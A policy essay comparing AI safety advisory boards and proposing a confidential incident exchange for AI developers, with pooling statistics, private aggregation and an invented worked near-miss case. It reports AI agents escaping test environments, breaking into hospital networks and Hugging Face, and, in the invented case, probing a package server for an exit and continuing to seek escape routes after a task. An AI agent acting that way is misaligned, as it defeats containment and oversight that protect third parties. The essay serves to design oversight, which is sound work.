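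Suppose a member learns that agents built on one company's model have been breaking into hospital networks in several EU countries. The alert would go through these steps:

1. The member drafts it, without needing a request from the AI Office. The draft gives a contact at the company, the facts and the reasons for concern.
2. The panel votes. An alert needs a simple majority of the members, which is 31 of the current 60.
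3. The AI Office evaluates the alert within two weeks. If it asks for more information, the two weeks run from the date when it has everything.
4. The AI Office either closes the alert or, after telling the board of national representatives, uses its powers. It can demand documents, evaluate the model, and ask the company to reduce the risk or withdraw the model.
5. If the AI Office acts, three panel members advise on the measures.

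The AI Office must therefore make a decision about an alert, but it does not have to take action. It also does not have to tell the panel why it closed an alert, although it must give reasons when it refuses a panel request for company documents. The US Department of Transportation, by contrast, must answer each recommendation from accident investigators in writing.

The panel needs the AI Office's help to see confidential evidence. If a third of the members agree, the member leading a task can ask the office to demand documents from a company. The office decides whether the request is necessary and proportionate. If it obtains the documents, it shows them only to that member and the two colleagues assigned to the task, for a limited time. Restricting access protects trade secrets, but an alert based on such documents would need at least 28 votes from members who had not read them and would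 have to trust their three colleagues' account.

Members also have a financial reason to wait for instructions. The Commission pays them for tasks that the AI Office has requested, so drafting an alert on their own initiative is apparently unpaid.

### Has the panel issued an alert?

The Commission does not appear to have announced any qualified alert. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, from November 25, 2026, describes the panel's work without mentioning one. There may still have been one, because the regulation requires the Commission to publish most of the panel's opinions and recommendations but does not list alerts by name among the things it must publish.

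The panel may not have needed one, because the AI Office was already looking into the most obvious case. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, cites a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents about their agents' break-ins. The AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information.

The panel held a special meeting on the incidents on October 9 and then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests. The office asked both companies about every case in which a model had broken containment, including whether it had affected the EU and what they had changed as a result. Complete answers would let the office compare failures at two rival developers. The panel was able to influence the requests without a vote or an alert only because the AI Office wanted its help.

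Alerts should matter more when the AI Office has missed a danger or would prefer to ignore it. It could well miss one, since the unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). But an alert may not help if the law does not cover the problem. Constantin reports that some lawyers argue the Act's research exemption covers a developer's internal testing. If they are right, the AI Office might have to close an alert about agents that escaped from a test, even if the panel had documented it well.

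### Panels that only assess evidence

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 through resolution 79/325. Its 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. The secretary-general proposes them after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. In February 2026, the Assembly approved the first members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against.

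The UN panel summarizes existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of non-military AI. It writes one main report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the panel can describe what a safety measure achieves but not tell governments to adopt it. The first report was due at a UN meeting on AI governance in Geneva in July 2026. The panel has no power to demand data from companies, and the United States, the government best placed to obtain such data from American developers, voted against appointing its members.

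The *International AI Safety Report* has a similar purpose, but its expert panel has a smaller role. More than 30 countries and international organizations, including China, India and the EU but not the United States, nominated the panel's members for the second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The panel reviews a draft and gives technical feedback, which the writers use "where appropriate". The chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has final responsibility. Neither the panel nor the report endorses any policy.

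This restraint probably makes it easier for experts from rival governments to work on the same text. The drawback is that no government has to respond to the findings, or even say whether it accepts them. Advisers can go further and recommend policies without formal power. The European Group on Ethics, which also advises the Commission, does this and can choose its own subjects, according to the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*.

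The same people may also sit on several boards. At least ten of the EU panel's 60 members, including Bengio and the panel's chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, helped to write, advise on or review the 2026 safety report. This overlap is understandable because few people know the subject well, but it means that agreement between the two bodies about a danger is weaker confirmation than agreement between two entirely separate groups.

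### Two boards that did not last

In April 2024 the US Department of Homeland Security announced an AI Safety and Security Board to advise it on using AI safely in critical infrastructure. President Biden had ordered its creation in October 2023. Of the 22 original members, 13 were company chief executives, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Nvidia and Delta Air Lines. The others included civil rights leaders, academics, a governor and a mayor.

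Chief executives can commit their companies to act, as senior officials do on the airlines' safety team, which is a reason to appoint them. But the homeland security board had no comparable agreed measures. It helped produce a framework of voluntary recommendations, which the department published in November 2024. The board therefore had the conflicts of interest of an industry task force but lacked its main advantage, which is that members commit their companies to agreed measures.

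In January 2025 President Trump revoked Biden's order, and the board's members lost their seats in the same dismissals as those of the Cyber Safety Review Board. The board ended because its existence depended on the administration's support, not because of its membership, and having some of the country's most powerful executives as members did not protect it.

Google's external ethics council lasted an even shorter time. The company announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on March 26, 2019, and dissolved it on April 4, before it had met. The eight members included a behavioral economist, a mathematician, a former diplomat, the head of a drone company and Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition to remove James because of her positions on transgender people and immigrants. The economist, Alessandro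 Acquisti, withdrew. Google then said the council could not function as the company had wanted.

Google seems to have wanted a range of political views as well as academic disciplines. But it chose the members privately and gave the council no decisions to make, so employees could reasonably see a seat as an honor rather than a job. An open call with published criteria, like the EU's, would have required Google to explain what expertise each member brought. Critics could then have argued about that explanation, though the dispute over James would have continued.

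### Company boards with and without power over releases

OpenAI has one board that can delay a model's release and another that only gives advice. The first, the Safety and Security Committee, consists of directors and is chaired by the computer scientist Zico Kolter. In *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), OpenAI said its leaders would brief the committee on safety tests before major releases. It also said the committee, along with the full board, could delay a release until the company had dealt with any safety concerns.

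This is real authority, but power over releases alone would not have stopped OpenAI's agents from breaking into Hugging Face, because they did so during a test. Outsiders also cannot easily tell how often the committee has used its power, because a safety delay looks much like any other unless the company explains it.

OpenAI formed its other board, the Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, in October 2025, initially with eight specialists in subjects such as psychology, psychiatry and human-computer interaction. They advise the company on what healthy use of AI looks like for teenagers and adults. According to OpenAI's announcement, *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), the company remains responsible for its decisions. The council can therefore warn the company that a new model may harm users in a mental health crisis, but it cannot delay the model's release.

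The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models suggests one way to give such advisers more influence. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that a company must assign responsibility for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance, and must give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. If OpenAI gave its well-being council part of the assurance work, the council would have a stronger claim to see test results before a release.

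The boards' formal terms differ as follows:

| Board | What it can see | Whom it advises | What must follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU scientific panel | Public evidence; company documents for three members if the AI Office agrees | AI Office and national authorities | A decision on each alert, normally within two weeks |
| UN scientific panel | Existing research | UN member states | Presentation of its annual report |
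| Safety report's expert panel | Drafts of the report | The chair and writers | The writers consider its comments |
| Homeland security board | What the department and members shared | Homeland security secretary | Nothing |
| Google's council | What Google would have chosen to show it | Google | Nothing |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Briefings on safety tests | OpenAI's full board, with which it shares authority | OpenAI must address its concerns if it delays a release |
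| OpenAI's well-being council | What OpenAI chooses to show it | OpenAI | Nothing |

The only board in the table that can hold back a model consists of the company's own directors. Among the boards made up of outsiders, only the EU panel can issue a warning that legally requires a decision, and it needs the regulator's permission to see confidential evidence.

### Which expertise is missing

The regulation on the EU panel calls for experts in fundamental rights, equality and the industries that use AI, as well as technical specialists. The European Commission lists the members' fields as including model evaluation, risk assessment, misuse, cybersecurity and the measurement of computing power. These fields suit a panel that deals mainly with the most capable models. Medicine, education and banking are not on the list, although some members may know them well. If a model began giving dangerous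 advice to patients, the panel might not have enough medical expertise to assess the harm.

Expertise in measurement also matters, because most evidence about a model comes from tests. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024) points out that the wording of a question can change a model's score substantially, and that repeating the same test can give noticeably different results. Statisticians and exam designers have dealt with these problems for decades, and a board that judges AI tests needs a statistician as much as a trial monitoring committee does. The paper proposes a standing group of independent researchers to set and update testing standards, housed either in the scientific panel or in the EU's separate Advisory Forum.

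### Who speaks for affected people

The EU leaves most representation of interests to the Advisory Forum, which includes companies and civil society groups, rather than to the scientific panel. According to Uuk, the forum elected two co-chairs in November 2026, one from the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital rights group, and one from a Portuguese AI company.

This separation lets the scientists give a technical opinion without negotiating it with industry. However, the forum cannot issue a qualified alert, so a group representing patients or deepfake victims would have to persuade a majority of the scientific panel that the harm amounted to an EU-level risk.

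A board's choice of subject can also leave people out. The 2026 safety report dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the first edition had covered, to focus on risks from the most capable models. Civil society groups reviewed the draft but could not comment on evidence the writers had not set out to collect. Civil rights leaders sat on the homeland security board, but chief executives held most of the seats.

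The FDA's drug committees usually have a consumer representative who can vote and an industry representative who cannot. This is a useful compromise, and an AI board could similarly include a user representative with a vote and a developer's engineer without one.

### Do mixed panels judge better?

Bringing different experts together helps only if they share what they know. Suppose one board member knows that an AI agent can get through certain firewalls, and another knows that many hospitals use them. Neither sees an urgent danger until they combine the two facts. Psychologists have studied this problem by dividing the important facts among the members of a group and checking whether the group finds the best answer.

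*Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (Lu, Yuan and McLeod, 2012) combined the results of 65 such studies. Groups with divided information were eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups in which everyone had all the facts. They also spent far more of their discussion on what everybody already knew than on what only some members knew. Most of these studies were short experiments on puzzles with a known answer, so a board with weeks to work and a good secretariat may do better. But the EU panel's confidentiality rule creates the same difficulty, because three members may hold facts they cannot fully share with the other 57.

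Other research gives modest support for mixing disciplines. In *The Effects of Team Diversity on Team Outcomes* (2007), Horwitz and Horwitz combined earlier studies of work teams and found that teams with varied skills and professional backgrounds performed somewhat better. Differences in age, sex and ethnicity had no clear effect. Affected people may know about harms that the specialists have never encountered, and the public may have more reason to trust a board that includes them. These are therefore probably better arguments for including them than the claim that any diverse group reasons better.

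A mixed board may also fail to agree, even after long discussion. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, Karger and colleagues asked specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent forecasting records, to estimate the risk of human extinction. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023) reports that the median AI specialist put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster at 0.38%. The participants debated for months and had incentives to persuade one another, but the two groups' estimates remained far apart.

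A board that published only a consensus would hide a disagreement of this size from the officials it advises. The EU panel can decide by majority vote whether to send an alert, but the AI Office would draw very different conclusions about the evidence from a vote of 31 to 29 than from a vote of 60 to none. The panel could include the vote and the minority's reasons in each alert. It could also ask members to record their estimates before they discuss the evidence, so that the AI Office can see whether the discussion changed anyone's mind.

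## How the designs differ, and a worked design for AI

The table compares the main cases by who runs them, who belongs, whether anyone must take part, what protects the people who share, where the data are kept, and who must act on a finding.

| Case | Host | Members | Compulsion | Protection | Where the data are | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation reports (ASRS) | NASA | Anyone in aviation can report | None | FAA waives penalties, with exceptions | NASA, without names | Nobody |
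| Rail close calls (C3RS) | NASA | Railroads that sign up | None | Employer promises not to discipline | NASA and the railroad's review team | Nobody; management decides |
| Patient safety organizations | Organizations on a federal list | Hospitals | None | Privilege in court | The organization | Nobody |
| ASIAS and CAST | MITRE for the data; government and industry for the team | Airlines, manufacturers, unions, agencies | None | Contracts bar punitive use | De-identified copies at MITRE | CAST members, once they agree |
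| Sentinel | Research institute under FDA contract | Insurers and health systems | None | Public health powers cover patient records | Each partner | FDA decides whether to act |
| Trial monitoring committees | Trial sponsor | Outside experts | Required for some emergency research | Charter keeps early results confidential | Independent statistician | Sponsor decides, but must investigate a safety warning |
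| FS-ISAC | Industry body | Financial companies | None | 2015 act, renewed only briefly | The center holds what members send | Each member, for itself |
| NTSB | Independent agency | Companies and unions join as parties | Subpoena | Analysis barred from damages suits | NTSB | Transportation Department must answer, but may refuse |
| EU scientific panel | European Commission | Up to 60 experts | AI Office can demand documents | Few members see company documents | AI Office | AI Office must decide on each alert |
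| Frontier Model Forum | Industry body | Largest developers | None | 2015 act covers part | Each developer | Nobody |
| Gold Eagle | Treasury and security agencies | Companies; anyone can report | None | 2015 act, with gaps | Carnegie Mellon platform | No published promise to patch |
| Super Intelligence Force | White House | Officials; six companies signed its accord | None in law | None yet | No exchange yet | Companies, by voluntary dates |

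Most bodies that ask people to report their own mistakes cannot punish them, and a law, contract or official promise limits how anyone can use the reports. The Super Intelligence Force is an exception because it would have companies report failures to a group that includes the head of the FTC. Sentinel needs less such protection because its partners count the side effects of other companies' drugs.

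Only the NTSB and the EU panel can draw on legal powers to get evidence, and the panel has to go through the AI Office. These powers work best on events that someone has already noticed, and are little help in finding near misses that nobody outside the company has heard of.

Most of the exchanges hold copies of their members' data. Sentinel's partners keep their own records and answer a common query. Developers in the Frontier Model Forum also keep their own records, but they exchange only selected warnings. Lawfare also points out that the forum lacks statutory authority, compulsory membership and government oversight.

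The last column has the most gaps. The Transportation Department must respond to the NTSB, and the AI Office must decide on an alert from the panel, but neither the NTSB nor the panel depends on confidential reports of near misses. The bodies that collect such reports cannot require anyone to respond. CAST comes closest to combining confidential reports with a duty to respond, which it does through agreement among its members.

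### What six developers gain by pooling

Suppose that a failure in which an agent under test reaches a machine outside the test happens once in 2 million sessions, and that six developers each run 1 million test sessions a month. Suppose also that engineers start looking for a common cause only when they see a second case, because one may be a fluke.

Each developer should expect half a failure a month, and the six together should expect three. For rare, independent events with an expected number *m*:

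chance of two or more = 1 − e^(−*m*) × (1 + *m*)

| | Expected failures in a month | Chance of two or more |
|---|---|---|
| One developer | 0.5 | 9% |
| At least one of the six, each working alone | 0.5 each | 43% |
| All six in a pool | 3 | 80% |

Each developer has a 91% chance of not seeing two failures, so the chance that none of the six sees two is 0.91⁶, or 57%. That leaves a 43% chance that at least one does. Whenever one developer has two failures, the pool also has at least two, so the difference between 80% and 43% is the chance that a month contains a repeated failure that no developer could have found alone.

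A single developer would have to collect data for six months to have the same 80% chance, and by then it may have replaced the model.

The calculation assumes that the six companies' systems are similar enough to fail in the same way and at the same rate. If only one company's models have the flaw, the pool contains only that company's failures, and the chance of two failures falls back to 9%. The pool would still show that the other five had found none, which the first company would want to know.

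All six also have to use the same definition. If three of them log these events as ordinary network errors, the pool would contain only 1.5 failures on average, and its chance of containing at least two would drop to 44%. Agreeing on a definition can take years. In 2022, Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents at critical infrastructure. Four years later, the incidents that companies must report still had no settled definition, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

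The least realistic assumption is that developers detect every failure. If each detects only half, the pool's chance again falls to 44%, but a single developer's falls proportionally more, from 9% to less than 3%.

Developers also differ in size. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that three providers account for more than 80% of AI deployments. If three large developers ran 80% of the 6 million sessions, each would have a 19% chance of seeing two failures, and each of the three small ones would have less than a 2% chance. The pool would still have an 80% chance. The small developers would gain the most from pooling, while the large ones would supply most of the data, so the large ones may need another reason to join.

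### Adding up the counts in private

A developer may be willing to contribute a count only if nobody else can see it. Additive secret sharing makes this possible. Suppose firms A, B and C found 4, 1 and 0 failures. Each firm splits its count into three pieces whose sum has the count as its last two digits. Firm A picks 37 and 82 at random, then chooses 85 so that the sum, 204, ends in 04. It keeps 37 and sends one of the other pieces to B and the other to C. B and C split and share their own counts in the same way.

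| | Piece held by A | Piece held by B | Piece held by C | Sum (last two digits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's count | 37 | 82 | 85 | 04 |
| B's count | 15 | 60 | 26 | 01 |
| C's count | 91 | 48 | 61 | 00 |
| **Sum (last two digits)** | 43 | 90 | 72 | 05 |

Each firm then announces only the sum of the pieces it holds. The announced sums are 43, 90 and 72, which add up to 205, and the last two digits give the total, 5. B received only the number 82 from A, which was no more likely with a count of 4 than with any other. A real exchange would use much longer numbers so that a large total would fit in the available digits.

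The total can still reveal something about the individual counts. B knows that it contributed 1, so it can work out that A and C had 4 between them. If B and C share their counts, they can work out A's count exactly. If the total were zero, everyone would know that every firm had found nothing.

Differential privacy limits this leak by adding random noise to the total before anyone sees it. A setting called epsilon controls the amount of noise. With an epsilon of 1, adding or removing one failure changes the probability of any published result by a factor of at most about 2.7, so an outsider cannot be confident that a particular failure took place. At this setting, the usual method for a simple count adds noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4.

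Noise of that size would hardly matter in a count of 5,000 failures, but it can obscure a count of only a few. If the exchange raised an alarm whenever the published figure was at least 1.5, the alarm would go off in 11% of months with no failures and stay silent in 30% of months with exactly two. Hiding a firm's whole contribution takes even more noise. If a firm might report up to four failures, the standard deviation has to be four times as large, about 5.7.

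Adding noise therefore suits common failures, such as wrong answers to medical questions. For rare failures, the members would have to accept an exact total and rely on a contract that restricts who sees it.

Neither method checks whether the firms report honestly. Firm A could have entered 0 instead of 4, and the arithmetic would still have worked. Secrecy makes a false count harder to notice, because nobody outside the firm sees it. An auditor would have to check inside each firm, perhaps by planting marked test records in the logs and seeing whether the query finds them.

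A count also doesn't show how the incidents happened. Five escapes could be unrelated accidents, or five agents could have used the same forgotten server, and the remedy would be different in each case. The exchange therefore needs a second channel for written accounts that only a few analysts and board members can read.

In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026) propose three levels of disclosure for model tests that could also work for incidents. The public would see general ratings, a developer would see confidential findings about its own models, and only people with security clearances would see details of dangerous abilities. They advise setting these levels from the first day, because officials tend to classify more and more when nobody has defined the limits.

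### Five possible hosts

The organization that runs the exchange will read those accounts, so both the engineers and their employers have to trust it. It also needs long-term funding.

**A regulator** can demand records and order a fix, so it is well suited to receive recommendations and the reports that companies must file by law. But it is a poor choice for collecting engineers' accounts of their own mistakes, as the FAA learned when its first reporting program received no reports in six months.

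**A non-regulating agency** avoids that problem. For AI, the closest American equivalent to NASA is probably the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes standards but does not enforce them. Trout and colleagues propose that NIST host a voluntary, anonymized database of AI incidents, modeled on NASA's system.

NIST also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which could cause problems. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) proposes moving the center's model testing to a new supervisor with enforcement powers and leaving its standards work at NIST. If Congress did this, the database should stay with the standards staff. Any government host is also vulnerable to political changes. In 2025, an administration dismissed one review board and cut off funding for an information-sharing center.

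**A research center** such as MITRE can work for the government under contract without being part of it. Nguyen and colleagues want such centers to test frontier models. They would pair a center that can handle classified work, such as RAND, with a civil liberties group, such as the Center for Democracy & Technology.

They would also have developers promise funding and access together for several years, including access to models used only internally, so that a company could not quietly withdraw either. The same terms would suit an exchange. OpenAI decided what METR could examine in METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, which shows why such terms are useful.

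Nguyen and colleagues warn that a body with early access to every developer's models would be among the world's most valuable targets for spies. A collection of written accounts of those models' flaws would attract spies too. This is a good reason to leave the full logs at the companies and store as little as possible centrally.

**An industry self-regulatory body** was the most popular idea of 2026. In July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for a federally overseen standards body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private regulator of American stockbrokers. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he proposed that its board include independent experts and open-source representatives. That month the administration was also considering a similar regulator that would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission, according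 to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026).

Thomas has worked out such a body in the most detail. His main provisions are:

- Any American company with a model trained on at least 10^26 computing operations would have to join. Foreign companies would have to follow the rules but could not be members.
- Independent members of the board would outnumber industry members by two or three, and each new one would need majority support from both groups.
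- A levy on companies that supply computing power would pay for the body, so it would not depend on any single developer.
- A government supervisor would approve every rule. It could also set a deadline for a rule on a particular subject and write its own if the body failed to respond adequately.
- Congress would exempt cooperation on safety from antitrust law, which the law article *Governing AI Without Agencies* treats as the main legal limit on private governance.

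Compulsory membership would fill the gaps that voluntary exchanges leave. But Thomas's body would also audit and penalize its members, so engineers would have the same reason to avoid it as pilots had to avoid the FAA. His proposed committee of safety officers from every developer, which could warn the board directly about new risks, is more useful for an exchange.

The developers' own plan had fewer safeguards. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the three companies were planning an authority with no government oversight. They had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order did not win enough support in the administration. The authority would set standards for testing models, reporting incidents and certifying auditors. The companies hoped to launch it by early 2027 but had not decided how enforcement would work.

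Its membership was also undecided. Meta and many developers of open models would probably be left out of the first round of assessments, according to *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026). In the pooling example, losing two of the six developers would reduce the chance of finding a repeated failure from 80% to 59%.

The Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, published two objections to self-regulation that September. In *Fear Itself*, Wilkins (2026) argues that companies can use "safety" to keep competitors out, and that talk of human extinction may distract people from more immediate harms. She wants democratic oversight that includes workers and civil society. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader*, Steele (2026) accepts a small role for self-regulatory bodies but says they cannot replace public regulation. He also warns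 against locking in a system that benefits a few established companies and their investors.

Some competitors share that worry. The head of Cohere, a Canadian AI company, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

These objections count most against letting companies write the rules for everyone. An exchange that approves no products has less power to harm competitors, but it could still exclude them. Exclusion would hurt the small developers in the pooling example most, because they had less than a 2% chance of spotting a repeated failure alone. Whoever runs the exchange should therefore admit any developer that meets published conditions.

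**A mutual insurer** belongs to the companies it insures. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani 2026) proposes one for frontier developers that would enforce standards, have members review one another's incidents, and pool safety research. Dattani and his two co-authors work for an AI insurance company, so they have a commercial interest in the idea.

If one member's accident raises everyone's costs, each member has a reason to watch the others. Operators of American nuclear plants share the cost of a major accident, and Reddy argues in a newsletter that this is partly why they set up a joint safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations.

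An insurer that covers a whole group may also pay for work that no member would fund alone. The Institute for Law & AI compares this to fire insurance, where making one house fire-resistant also protects its neighbors, and an insurer that covers the whole neighborhood captures much more of the benefit than the owner does. If research into safer test environments cost $30 million and saved each of six developers $10 million in expected losses, no developer would pay for it alone, but their mutual would spend $30 million to save $60 million.

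However, an insurer has a serious weakness as a host, because a developer that fears a higher premium has a reason to hide a near miss that led to no claim. Past claims would also go out of date quickly as agents improve. Trout and colleagues report that the length of task an agent can complete on its own is doubling about every four months.

Insurers might do more good as funders. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* points to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American auto insurers pay to rate cars. The insurers pay for crashes, so they lose money if the ratings are wrong. If insurers helped fund an AI exchange, some of its backers would want accurate counts even when those counts embarrassed developers.

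The best combination is probably a research center that works under contract to a non-regulating agency and gets part of its funding from a levy like Thomas's. The center would hold the written accounts and run the queries. A regulator or self-regulatory body would receive only the recommendations and make sure companies answered them.

### One near miss, from report to reply

The following case is invented. It assumes that Congress has given engineers legal protection for their reports and that six developers have signed contracts with such a center.

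On March 1 an engineer at one of the developers is running a hacking test. The agents can download software only from an internal package server. One agent discovers that this server also forwards requests to the internet, and it tries to reach a university's computer. A firewall at the edge of the company's network blocks the attempt. The event has harmed nobody, and the company probably has no legal duty to report it.

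The engineer sends the center a written account that evening and gets a receipt. The legal protection covers her account but not the logs. The logs stay at the company, and investigators can still demand them.

Two analysts read the account and call her to ask how the agent found the route. On March 3 they warn all six developers that package servers may forward traffic out of a test. The warning describes the flaw but omits the agent, the university and the date. Other developers may still guess that something has happened, but they can check their own servers the same day.

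#### The query

On March 8 the center sends each developer the same query for the number of test sessions in the past three months that included a request sent through a package server to an address outside the approved list. The contracts already define "test", "session" and "approved list", so no one has to negotiate them now.

The developers split their counts into pieces, as firms A, B and C did, but send the final sums only to the center. They do the same with a second number, which is 1 if the developer found any cases and 0 if it found none. The center learns that there were seven failures in 18 million sessions and that they occurred at four of the six developers, but not which four. Each developer's external auditor confirms that the query also found the test records the auditor had planted.

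Seven failures in 18 million sessions is one in about 2.6 million. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one in 6.4 million to one in 1.2 million. Adding noise would widen that range, so the center adds none. The contracts allow only the center's analysts, the board and the task force to see the figures.

The center does not know which companies to ask for details, so it invites all six to send written accounts and receives two more.

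#### The board's judgment

The advisory board meets on March 22. Its nine voting members include security engineers, AI researchers, a statistician and a representative of people who use the models. An engineer from one developer explains how package servers work and leaves before the discussion. The members first write down how likely they think agents would be to look for another way out if the developers closed this one.

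All three accounts involve the same free server software, which forwards requests by default. The board unanimously agrees that this default setting is the immediate cause. But in two of the accounts, the agents kept looking for a way out after they had finished the task, which a server setting cannot explain. Six members conclude that training probably contributed. The other three think two accounts are too few to tell.

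The board recommends that every developer turn off forwarding by April 9. It also recommends that each developer repeat the test by May 21 with the route closed, and report whether its agents look for another route. The board publishes both recommendations, the votes and the minority's reasons, without naming a company.

#### The task force's reply

The recommendations reach the task force on March 24. Each developer has sent an executive who can make commitments for the company, and government officials also take part. Under the contracts, every developer must answer in writing within 30 days. It can accept a recommendation, reject it with reasons or propose an alternative. It must name the person responsible and give a date for any action it promises.

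If a developer does not answer, the task force says so publicly. A supervisor like the one Thomas describes could then set a deadline for a binding rule and write the rule itself if necessary. It would work from the board's recommendations and never see the engineer's account.

The task force publishes its reply on April 23. All six developers turned off forwarding by April 9. Five will repeat the test by May 21. The sixth declines because it is about to retire the model, but promises to test the replacement by June 30, before releasing it.

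The reply also sets July 12 as the date for rerunning the query, when the route will have been closed for three months. If the change had made no difference and developers ran as many sessions as before, the chance of all seven failures falling in the first of the two periods would be only 1 in 128, so finding none in the second would be good evidence that the fix had worked. One month without a failure would not be enough, since about one month in ten would have none at the old rate.
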